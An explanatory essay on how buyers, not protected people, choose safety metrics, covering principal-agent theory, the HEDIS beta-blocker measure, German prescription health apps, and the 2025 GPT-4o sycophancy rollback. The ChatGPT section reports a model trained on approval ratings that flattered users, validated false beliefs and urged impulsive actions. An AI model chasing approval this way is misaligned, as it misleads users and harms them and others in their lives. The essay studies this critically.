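# When the buyer of an AI safety metric is not the person it protects

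## How a buyer shapes a safety metric

A safety metric is a number that people use to judge how well a product protects those it could harm. For a chatbot, it might be how often the software responds properly when someone mentions suicide. For a hospital's note-taking software, it might be the share of notes that contain a dangerous error. In much of the market for AI and software, an insurer, employer, hospital or online platform, rather than the person at risk, chooses the metric or accepts the one the seller proposes, because that organisation signs the contract and pays the bill. This arrangement is older than AI. By 1991, American employers were working out how to measure their employees' medical care. Economists developed the theory of the problem using examples such as teachers and building contractors.

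When a company offers its staff a chatbot for stress and low mood, the company is the buyer. It pays for the product and sets or accepts the terms for judging it. The firm that built the chatbot is the vendor. An employee who uses the chatbot is both the user and the protected person, meaning whoever gets hurt if the product fails. Often the user and the protected person are different people. If the same company buys software that ranks job applications, the user is a recruiter, and the protected person is an applicant who never touches the software and may not know it exists. The applicant has no subscription to cancel and usually no way to notice that the software got something wrong.

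### What the buyer decides

The buyer decides what to measure. The company could count how many employees enrol with the chatbot or how many minutes a week they spend on it, which are engagement metrics. Or it could measure how their symptom scores change, which is an outcome metric. Enrolment takes almost no effort to record, while tracking symptoms requires employees to repeat a questionnaire weeks later, so buyers often settle for a proxy, an easier-to-measure quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

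It decides whom to count: everyone on the payroll, everyone who enrolled, or only those who finished.

The buyer sets the threshold for success. If success means a distress score under 10, an employee who goes from 10 to 9 counts as a success, but one who goes from 22 to 11 does not. A vendor that knows the threshold has reason to spend its time on people who already score near it.

The buyer also decides who measures safety. The vendor holds the data and can produce a figure more cheaply than an outside evaluator, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

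The choice of whom to count can make an ineffective product look effective. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 employees start with the chatbot. Forty finish the programme, and 30 of those feel better after three months. Of the 60 who drop out, 15 feel better. The vendor can truthfully report that 75% of the people who completed the programme improved, though the figure for everyone who started is 45%. If 45 out of 100 similar employees without the chatbot also feel better after three months, the chatbot had no effect. The 75% is then a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who is counted rather than by the product. It arises because people who are recovering anyway find it easier to finish the programme.

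Counting everybody still leaves regression to the mean, the tendency of people measured at a bad moment to score better later without any treatment. In another invented example, each of 100 employees scores 16 on a distress scale in a random half of all weeks and 8 in the other half, for a long-run average of 12. The employees who score 16 this week, about 50 people, sign up for the chatbot. A month later, roughly half of them score 16 and half score 8, so the group's average has fallen from 16 to about 12, a 25% improvement without any treatment. People look for help when they feel bad, so a before-and-after figure for a health product will usually include some of this effect. A comparison group that starts on the same terms, ideally assigned by lottery, addresses both problems, but it costs money, and a vendor with a good-looking figure has little reason to volunteer one.

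### How the metric gets into the deal

A buyer can use a metric in the tender, when it announces what it wants and vendors bid. The metric can be a requirement for bidding or a criterion for scoring bids, and the vendor usually supplies the number because the buyer has not used the product yet. After the contract is signed, a service-level agreement (SLA) sets operating targets such as accuracy or turnaround time, often with penalties for missing them. Platforms set accuracy targets for outsourced content moderation this way.

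A contract can also tie payment directly to the result. Under a performance guarantee, the vendor collects its fee and repays part of it if it misses a target. Under withheld payment, the buyer withholds part of the fee until the result is known. On a $100,000 contract with 20% at stake, the vendor either holds $100,000 and may have to return $20,000, or holds $80,000 and waits to learn whether it will receive the rest. The sums are the same, but if the two sides disagree about the measurement, whoever already has the $20,000 is in the better position. Both arrangements are performance-based contracts, in which some or all of the payment depends on agreed measures. Such contracts are a familiar way of selling digital health programmes to employers.

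### What paying for one measure does to the rest

The standard model of what happens next comes from two economists, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal (here, the buyer) pays an agent (the vendor) who has several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort t to put into each task and bears a private cost C(t). The principal receives a benefit B(t), which it may be unable to observe. What it can observe is a noisy signal of some of the effort, and it pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of signal. The agent raises its effort on each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

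αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Here Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, the cost of the last unit. If an hour of work is equally tiring on every task, the marginal cost is the same for all of them, so the agent will work on two tasks at once only when α₁ = α₂. If the buyer can't measure task 2, α₂ is zero, and the buyer can get any of task 2 done only by setting α₁ to zero as well and paying a flat fee.

That is the extreme case. More generally, when the agent does some of both tasks and only task 1 is measurable, the best rate for it is

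α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each extra unit of task 1. The numerator is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one, and it can be negative. The denominator cuts the rate further when the signal is noisy (σ₁² is its variance) and the agent dislikes risk (r measures how much).

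Holmstrom and Milgrom use the flat-fee result to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work, so they can reward speed with less risk to quality. The result assumes that the agent will do a fair amount of work without incentive pay, which seems a safer assumption for a builder who takes pride in the work than for a start-up short of cash.

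The gap is bigger when the buyer is not the person harmed. B₂ is the value of the unmeasured task *to the principal*. The homeowner has to live in the badly finished house, but an employer may never hear that its chatbot mishandled an employee's suicidal message. The B₂ behind the employer's contract can therefore be far smaller than the harm to the employee. A small B₂ raises the rate for enrolment that is best for the buyer.

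Suppose the chatbot vendor has ten staff hours a week for this client. An hour of promotion brings in 8 enrolments, and an hour of review lets a clinician read 4 conversations that the software has flagged as risky. The client pays $10 per enrolment and nothing for review, so the vendor spends all ten hours on promotion. It earns $800 from 80 enrolments, and no clinician reads the flagged conversations.

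Now the company adds $20 per reviewed conversation. An hour of promotion and an hour of review both earn the vendor $80, so it has no financial reason to prefer either, and the company can ask for six hours of promotion and four of review. It gets 48 enrolments and 16 reviews for the same $800. At $15 a review, the vendor would earn more by spending all its time on promotion, and at $25 it would earn more by spending it all on review, though diminishing returns would make the switch less abrupt in practice. A worse problem is that the number of reviews is itself a proxy. A clinician who skims eight conversations an hour doubles the vendor's hourly income from reviewing. If the company cannot tell a careful review from a skimmed one, it may do better to pay a flat $800 and specify the hours.

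### The case for letting buyers choose

A large buyer is still better placed than individual users to pick the metric. One employee sees only a handful of conversations with the chatbot, but a large employer or an insurer can pool the records of many thousands of people and estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations. It can pay a clinician or a statistician to examine those records. It also has the leverage, which no single user has, to demand changes as a condition of renewal.

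Users also often cannot judge a product's quality even after using it. Economists call such products credence goods. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, are an example. National Quality Forum's *Good Measures Improve Clinical Care* describes a randomised trial in which 7.2% of heart attack patients on the drug died, against 9.8% of the control group, a gap so clear that the trial ended nine months early. That is a large benefit, about one death avoided for every 38 patients treated, but it can be seen only by comparing outcomes across many patients. A survivor cannot know whether the drug was the reason, and a patient whose doctor forgot to prescribe it does not know that anything is missing.

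All this lets the buyer choose well, but the buyer also needs a motive to do so. The best historical evidence that buyers sometimes have one is HEDIS, the set of standard measures that purchasers use to compare US health plans.

### HEDIS and the beta-blocker measure

Around 1990, American employers were moving their staff into managed care plans, which often received a fixed payment per member and so could make money by providing less care. Managed Care's *HEDIS Is the Hassle That Became a Habit* says this worry led employers and consultants to call for a way to evaluate care. According to McIntyre, Rogers and Heier's *Overview, History, and Objectives of Performance Measurement*, an association of health plans called the HMO Group released the first draft of the HEDIS measures in 1991, together with Bull HN, Digital Equipment, GTE, Xerox and the consultancy Towers Perrin. A year later the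 project moved to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit. NCQA's *1992* (2015) presents the move as a way to free the measures from the influence of interested parties. In 1997 NCQA added an audit of how plans produce their figures.

One early measure was the percentage of heart attack patients who received a prescription for a beta-blocker within seven days of leaving hospital. Running Hospital's *Three for the Road* (2007) reproduces the opening of a "eulogy" for the measure by the physician Thomas Lee, who says it was used from 1996 until its retirement on 8 May 2007. NCQA dropped it because nearly everyone passed. Relias Media's *NCQA highlights benefits of quality measurement* reports a rise from 62% in 1996 to more than 96%, and an NCQA estimate that this saved 4,200 to 5,300 lives over the decade. The estimate comes from the organisation that ran the measure,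 and there was no comparison group. Clinical guidelines also encouraged doctors to prescribe beta-blockers, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Still, a randomised trial supported this proxy, and the people it was meant to protect very probably benefited.

The measure still counted prescriptions. MDedge's *Outpatient Use of Beta-Blockers to Be Measured* cites an NCQA report in which 98% of privately insured patients got the prescription in 2006, but only 72% were still taking the drug six months after the heart attack. NCQA moved to a successor measure that requires 180 days of treatment. Arizona Care Network's *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* (2026) lists the groups the new measure excludes, including patients over 80 with frailty and older Medicare members living long-term in institutions. There are good medical reasons for these exclusions, but they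 mean that a plan's score doesn't reflect how those patients fare.

The medical evidence has also changed. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five randomised trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Of those on beta-blockers, 8.1% died or had another heart attack or heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not on them (hazard ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). NCQA's *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* still justifies the successor measure with guidelines from 2011 and 2013 that recommend the drug for such patients. The measure does not appear in NCQA's *2027 Health Plan Ratings Required HEDIS and CAHPS Measures* (2026), so the delay in updating it probably does little harm.

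It is harder to establish whether HEDIS as a whole improves care. In MDedge's *Quality Is Rising, Driven by Public Reporting, Group Says*, NCQA's president argues that it does, because plans that publish their scores perform up to 16% better than plans that do not. But plans with poor scores have a reason to keep them private, so a selection effect could account for much of the difference. Doctors have also raised the multitask worry. *Clinical Concerns About Clinical Performance Measurement* (2007) warns that measuring care of small benefit can divert attention from more important, unmeasured care.

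To the buyers' credit, employers wanted more than counts of prescriptions. As its title suggests, *Dissatisfied with HEDIS, employers say, 'Give us the outcome FACCTS'* reports that they pressed for measures of results, and NCQA has since moved in that direction. In the 2027 ratings, control of high blood pressure has a weight of 3, patient experience has a weight of 1.5, and most measures of whether a service took place have a weight of 1.

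A buyer and a patient can still need different things from a metric. NCQA's 2026 *Proposed Measure Retirements for HEDIS MY 2027* proposes retiring ten measures. One tracks cholesterol testing in people who have both schizophrenia and cardiovascular disease. Only 77 of 278 Medicaid plans could report a rate for 2025, and those plans had about 91 such patients each on average, too few for a reliable score. Another tracks new opioid prescriptions that last long enough to put patients at risk of continued use. NCQA's reasons for retiring it include its overlap with another opioid measure, a flat trend and "limited to no value for plan differentiation". A measure that barely separates plans is of little use to an employer choosing between them. But the average rate for Medicare plans in 2025 was 13.9%, and similar rates at other plans do not make the patients counted in that figure any safer.

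## ChatGPT and the use of users' own approval as a metric

Someone who asks ChatGPT at home about a quarrel with a sister is both the user and the protected person, with no employer or insurer in between. A subscriber is also the buyer. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role in training ChatGPT, and within days it withdrew the resulting model. This suggests that the trouble with safety metrics doesn't come only from letting outsiders choose them.

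### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

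The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but giving weight to a new signal takes weight from the old ones. In an invented example, an honest answer advising the user to apologise scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while an agreeable answer that takes the user's side scores 5 and 9. If quality carries 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If it carries 50%, the agreeable answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

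OpenAI believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a language model's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its users. This includes more than agreeing with false claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it has both contradicted and flattered the user. The updated GPT-4o also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

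OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no release test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

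The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had therefore contributed to both the update's release and its withdrawal. Users also disagreed about this kind of behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some people who complained that feedback from a chatbot that validates any position is meaningless, and others who valued the validation and credited it with real improvements in mental health.

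All of this is OpenAI's own early assessment, which does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

### Heavy use and wellbeing

The user signals that OpenAI watched before a launch included approval and usage. A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies relevant to whether more use means more benefit.

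In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Averaging time spent or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over all users would therefore give little information about the people most likely to depend on the chatbot.

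The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), was a randomised trial that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

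But the trial let participants choose how long to talk instead of randomising it, so a bad month may have led some of them to talk more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group had a chatbot, so the change could reflect holidays or the season.

The trial's randomised comparison is less gloomy. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes for people with text. For a given amount of use, they were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This last result is weaker evidence because the assigned version influenced how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the randomisation. The trial gives no good reason to treat total minutes as a measure of benefit or harm, though long daily use may well be a warning sign in an individual.

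### What flattering answers do to people

The 2026 experiments are closer to the GPT-4o problem because they vary the flattery itself. Cheng and colleagues first measured how common flattery is, and found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

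In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

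The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so these gaps combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot at all. The sycophantic group consistently felt more understood than the other chatbot groups, felt better afterwards and found the conversations more helpful. But they also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

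That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ in emotional wellbeing. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so ordinary use might show a smaller effect. Still, a company that looked only at ratings after each session would have seen a clear success and missed the decline.

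In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they would most want to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

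More flattery does not always win more approval, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's default behaviour with an "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they rated the objective one lowest, with a satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. Their ratings of the default and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

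On this evidence, a company that relied on approval ratings could reject its most accurate version and fail to notice its least accurate one. However, participants could not penalise factual errors, because they were discussing opinions and the accuracy test was separate. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked its bluntness rather than its honesty. If so, a more tactful version might close much of the gap. In a second task, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the final quality was about the same whichever version they used.

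### OpenAI's tests since the rollback

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have stopped the update.

In October 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's default model revised with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fall short of the behaviour the company wants. OpenAI also created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the share of responses that followed the company's rules rose from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence and from 77% to 91% on suicide. These gains are large, but OpenAI both wrote the rules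 and reported the scores.

OpenAI also published estimates of how many people are at risk. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that each week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. If all of them had a terrible experience, an approval score averaged over all users would hardly change.

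By August 2026, OpenAI was running its mental-health tests on GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning setting, which it says covers the vast majority of use. This is a good choice because the model might score better at higher settings than at the one most people use. The same release included OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18.

On 31 August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an outside check based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Like VERA-MH, a chatbot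 safety test built by a company that sells to employers, the check measured what models write to simulated users, which is a proxy for what happens to real ones. Such tests are good evidence that the answers have improved, but they cannot establish how much better off distressed users are than in April 2025.

### Approval in the moment and on reflection

OpenAI chose the metric in the GPT-4o episode, so the episode does not show that users choose badly and that somebody else should choose for them. The company decided to count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much weight to give them, and it launched the model despite its testers' doubts. Users who pressed thumbs-up were reacting to a conversation, and few would have thought they were voting to train the next model to agree with them.

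The 500 people in the choice study are a harder case for this defence, because they did choose, and most chose the flattering chatbot. But they chose after three short exchanges with each chatbot, without knowing how three weeks of flattery might affect their satisfaction with friends and family. Their choice was a momentary preference. A considered preference is what someone would endorse with time to think and knowledge of the consequences. The two can coincide, as when a grieving person wants comfort tonight and is still glad of it next year.

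*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on where users' approval diverges from their interests. The study searched more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when users had visibly acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message it had drafted. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method partly produces this contrast, because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases. The contrast still shows that users can rate such conversations differently once they have seen the result.

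A later rating would catch that kind of regret, so OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction makes sense. But it would not catch everything. Sharma and colleagues also found users who had adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, and these conversations got more thumbs-up than average. Asking the users again a month later would probably produce the same approval. Users need accurate information as well as time to form a considered preference, and someone else may have to check the facts.

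Instead of training a chatbot directly on raw approval, companies often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgment. Selecting answers by the model's scores did not substantially change the rate of such responses. This is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, but it also means that the preference model gave users little protection.

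Even a perfect measure of what users would endorse on reflection would leave out the other person in a user's quarrel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users were less likely to apologize to that person when the chatbot flattered them, and user ratings don't measure that loss to the other person.

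## Germany's prescription health apps and the data that set their price

Doctors in Germany can prescribe apps much as they prescribe drugs. These apps are called DiGA, short for *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications). Some help people stop smoking, and others help them relearn language after brain damage. A statutory health insurer pays for the app, but the patient bears the harm if it fails. Since January 2026, German law has required at least 20% of an app's price to depend on performance. Parliament chose which kinds of data manufacturers must report as evidence of performance, and left insurers and manufacturers to negotiate how those data affect the price.

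### From device approval to price

The manufacturer first needs a CE mark, which shows that the app meets European rules for medical devices. It then applies to BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, for a place in the DiGA directory. The other conditions include data protection, data security and evidence of a "positive healthcare effect", according to the law firm Covington (2026). If the app contains AI, the manufacturer must also state that it complies with the EU's AI Act where that law applies.

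An app with a finished study can get a permanent listing. If the early data look promising but the study is still to come, BfArM can list the app provisionally, and insurers pay for it while the manufacturer gathers the evidence. Apps in the higher risk class IIb, eligible under DiGA law since 2024, need the evidence from the start. Covington counts more than 75 apps that have become available since September 2020. About 65% have permanent approval, 15% have provisional approval, and just over 20% have lost coverage.

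Once an app is in the directory, a doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe it, or the insurer can approve it directly. The insurer sends the patient an activation code, and the manufacturer receives a fixed amount for the prescription period, usually 90 days. The manufacturer sets this price at first, then negotiates a new one with the GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of statutory health insurers. If they cannot agree, an arbitration board decides.

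Insurers pay the same fixed amount whether a patient completes the whole course or enters the code, looks around and never comes back. This explains much of the pressure to tie payment to performance.

### The trials behind a listing

According to BVMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies, BfArM requires manufacturers to provide a quantitative study that compares patients who use the app with patients who do not. The study can show a medical benefit, such as better quality of life or a shorter illness. Most apps can instead show an improvement in the process of care, such as patients sticking to their treatment or understanding their condition better. Class IIb apps must show a medical benefit.

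A manufacturer has to prove that its app benefits patients to get a permanent listing, but a favourable study can still overstate the benefit. Patients in an app trial usually know whether they received the app. If they also rate their own symptoms, those who have used it for three months may report feeling better partly because they hoped it would work. The benefit may be real but could well be smaller than reported.

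If more patients drop out of the app group than the control group, an app that has no effect can appear to work. In a hypothetical trial of such an app, 50 of the 100 patients in each group get better. If 20 patients leave the app group and 10 leave the control group, and none of them had improved, the improvement rate among the remaining patients is 63% (50 of 80) with the app and 56% (50 of 90) without it. Researchers can reduce this problem by analysing everyone who started, but they then have to make assumptions about the missing results.

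### What the success measurement counts

These studies cover a limited group of patients under trial conditions. To find out what happens in ordinary care, parliament created a second kind of evidence in March 2024, the *anwendungsbegleitende Erfolgsmessung*, or AbEM (roughly, "measuring success during use"). It has no control group, and the law lists three things to measure: how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are with its quality, and how they rate their own health.

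The health ministry set out the details in an ordinance, the *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung*. It published its reasoning with the October 2025 draft (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2025). The federal law gazette printed the final version on 29 January 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

Manufacturers of permanently listed apps have had to collect quarterly usage data since the third quarter of 2026. They report twice a year, and the first report, covering the second half of 2026, is due on 15 April 2027. It must include the average minutes of use and number of sessions per week, and the number of patients who stopped early. For a prescription of 90 days or more, a patient counts as having stopped after three weeks without opening the app, even if they come back later. For shorter prescriptions, the limit is 25% of the prescription period.

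The manufacturer takes the measurements. BfArM checks whether the figures are plausible and can ask for more information, but the manufacturer is responsible for their accuracy.

An early draft of the ordinance would have excluded patients who stopped using an app from its average minutes of use, but the final version counts everyone. Excluding them would have created a large selection effect. If 60 out of 100 patients use an app for an hour a week and the other 40 give up and average 5 minutes, the app's average is 60 minutes without the dropouts and 38 minutes with them.

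Reports on patients' satisfaction and self-rated health come later, with the first due on 15 April 2028. Under the ministry's draft, patients rate five statements about the app from 0 to 10, including whether it worked reliably and how likely they are to recommend it to friends and relatives. Near the end of the prescription, they also compare their health with what it was before they started, on a seven-point scale from "very much worse" to "very much better". From January 2028, manufacturers must also use a scientifically validated questionnaire for the patient's illness, at the start and at the end, if a suitable one exists. The first report of those results is due in April 2029 under the draft.

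The illness-specific questionnaire is the best of these measures because it does not rely on a patient's memory of how they felt three months ago, but it still cannot separate the app's effect from regression to the mean. Some apps will never report on health, because the ordinance exempts them from both health measures if their manufacturers proved only an improvement in the process of care to get them listed. The ministry's reason is that the original study had no health result to compare with. That is fair, but it means insurers will know least about the health of patients using the apps with no proven medical benefit.

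Patients don't have to answer the surveys, and the manufacturer may send them only one reminder. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 patients improve. If half of them answer the survey but only a fifth of the others do, the results will cover 250 patients who improved and 100 who did not, so the app will appear to help 71% of patients instead of 50%. The manufacturer has to report the response rate, here 35%, from which readers can see that the results may be biased, but not whether they are too high or too low.

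BfArM publishes an app's results once the manufacturer has reported usage data for at least 200 patients in a single quarter. The early draft set the threshold at 30. SVDGV, the main association of DiGA manufacturers, objected that 30 was too few and proposed 271 in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Zweiten Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025). It used the standard formula for estimating a percentage from a random sample:

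n = Z²·p·(1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of patients, p is the expected share with some characteristic, E is the acceptable margin of error, and Z depends on the desired confidence level. SVDGV chose p = 0.5, the most cautious value, with a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, and gave a figure of 271 patients. But 95% confidence means Z = 1.96, which gives 385 patients; 271 corresponds to 90% confidence.

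SVDGV was still right about the threshold of 30 patients, which would have meant a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 200 patients, the margin is about 7 points. But the threshold applies to patients with usage data, and many of them may skip the survey. If 40 of the 200 answer, the margin for the survey results is about 15 points, not counting any bias from who chose to respond.

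The planned summary of answers to the health question could also hide patients who get worse. Under the ministry's draft, manufacturers would report the mean, its standard error, the median and the upper and lower quartiles. Suppose that 20 out of 100 patients answer "much worse", 10 answer "unchanged" and 70 answer "somewhat better". On a scale from 1 to 7, the mean is 4.3, slightly better than "unchanged". The median is "somewhat better" and the lower quartile is "unchanged". None of these figures shows that a fifth of the patients deteriorated. A count of patients who felt worse would show this, and manufacturers could produce it from the answers they already have.

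### An app that works quickly and an app that never works

Minutes of use are easy to record, but it is unclear whether more use is better. Suppose doctors prescribe two insomnia apps for 12 weeks each. App A teaches patients a new sleep routine. They use it for an hour a week, sleep well after four weeks and stop opening it. App B is pleasant to use but doesn't improve sleep, and its patients use it for an hour a week for all 12 weeks.

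| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per week | 20 | 60 |
| Patients counted as stopping early | All | None |
| Recommended average minutes per week | 20 | 60 |
| Actual use as a share of recommended use | 100% | 100% |
| Improvement in insomnia score | 8 points | 0 points |

Suppose each app costs €200, of which €40 depends on performance. If the contract pays the €40 in proportion to minutes of use, with the full amount at 60 minutes a week, the insurer pays about €173 per patient for app A and €200 for app B, which doesn't work. App A's manufacturer could raise its income by adding daily reminders or stretching four weeks of lessons to twelve, neither of which would improve patients' sleep.

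As a partial correction, the ordinance requires each manufacturer to state with its first report how many minutes and sessions a week it recommends, and why. The ministry says this puts the results in context by letting readers compare actual use with recommended use. The recommendation must not contradict the findings of the app's approval study, and new approval studies must record usage for this purpose.

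In the example, comparing actual use with recommended use removes the penalty on app A. Both apps reach 100% of their recommended use, and both earn €200. But the comparison doesn't show that app B is useless, because patients can follow a recommendation fully without benefiting. It also doesn't change the dropout figure, which still includes everyone who recovered in week four and stopped using app A. The correction also depends on how the manufacturer of app A words its recommendation. If it recommends 60 minutes a week, the right amount while patients are learning the routine, its patients will appear to have completed only a third of the treatment.

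A manufacturer also has a reason to recommend as little use as its study allows, since a low target is easier to meet. The two apps differ only in their symptom scores. If the contract paid the €40 for improvement on the illness-specific questionnaire, app A would receive €200 and app B €160. That would be closer to how Medicare, the US public insurer, pays under its ACCESS model.

SVDGV's response to the early draft describes real apps that behave like app A. People who use NichtraucherHelden or Smoke Free to stop smoking usually log in every day at first, whenever they want a cigarette. After a few weeks the craving fades, and reminders from the app could bring it back. Forgetting about the app is then part of the recovery, but a patient who doesn't open it for three weeks counts as a dropout. So does someone who learns physical exercises from videos and keeps doing them without the videos.

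The ministry's reporting format should help a little, because manufacturers have to break down usage and dropouts by week. A doctor could see, for example, that patients leave a smoking app in week eight rather than week one. The ministry suggests comparing this pattern with the app's design. A doctor can make that judgement, but it is difficult to write into a payment formula.

### What each side wants to count

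The insurers do not appear to be pushing for minutes of use as the measure. The vdek (2025), an association of statutory insurers, opposed any compulsory share for AbEM in its entry on the ordinance in the German parliament's lobby register. It wanted to leave the rules to the contracting parties. This makes sense for a buyer with bargaining power, because negotiation lets insurers argue about a smoking app and a back-pain app separately, while a fixed formula would protect manufacturers from arbitrary demands. If the measure is negotiated, the choice might never become public.

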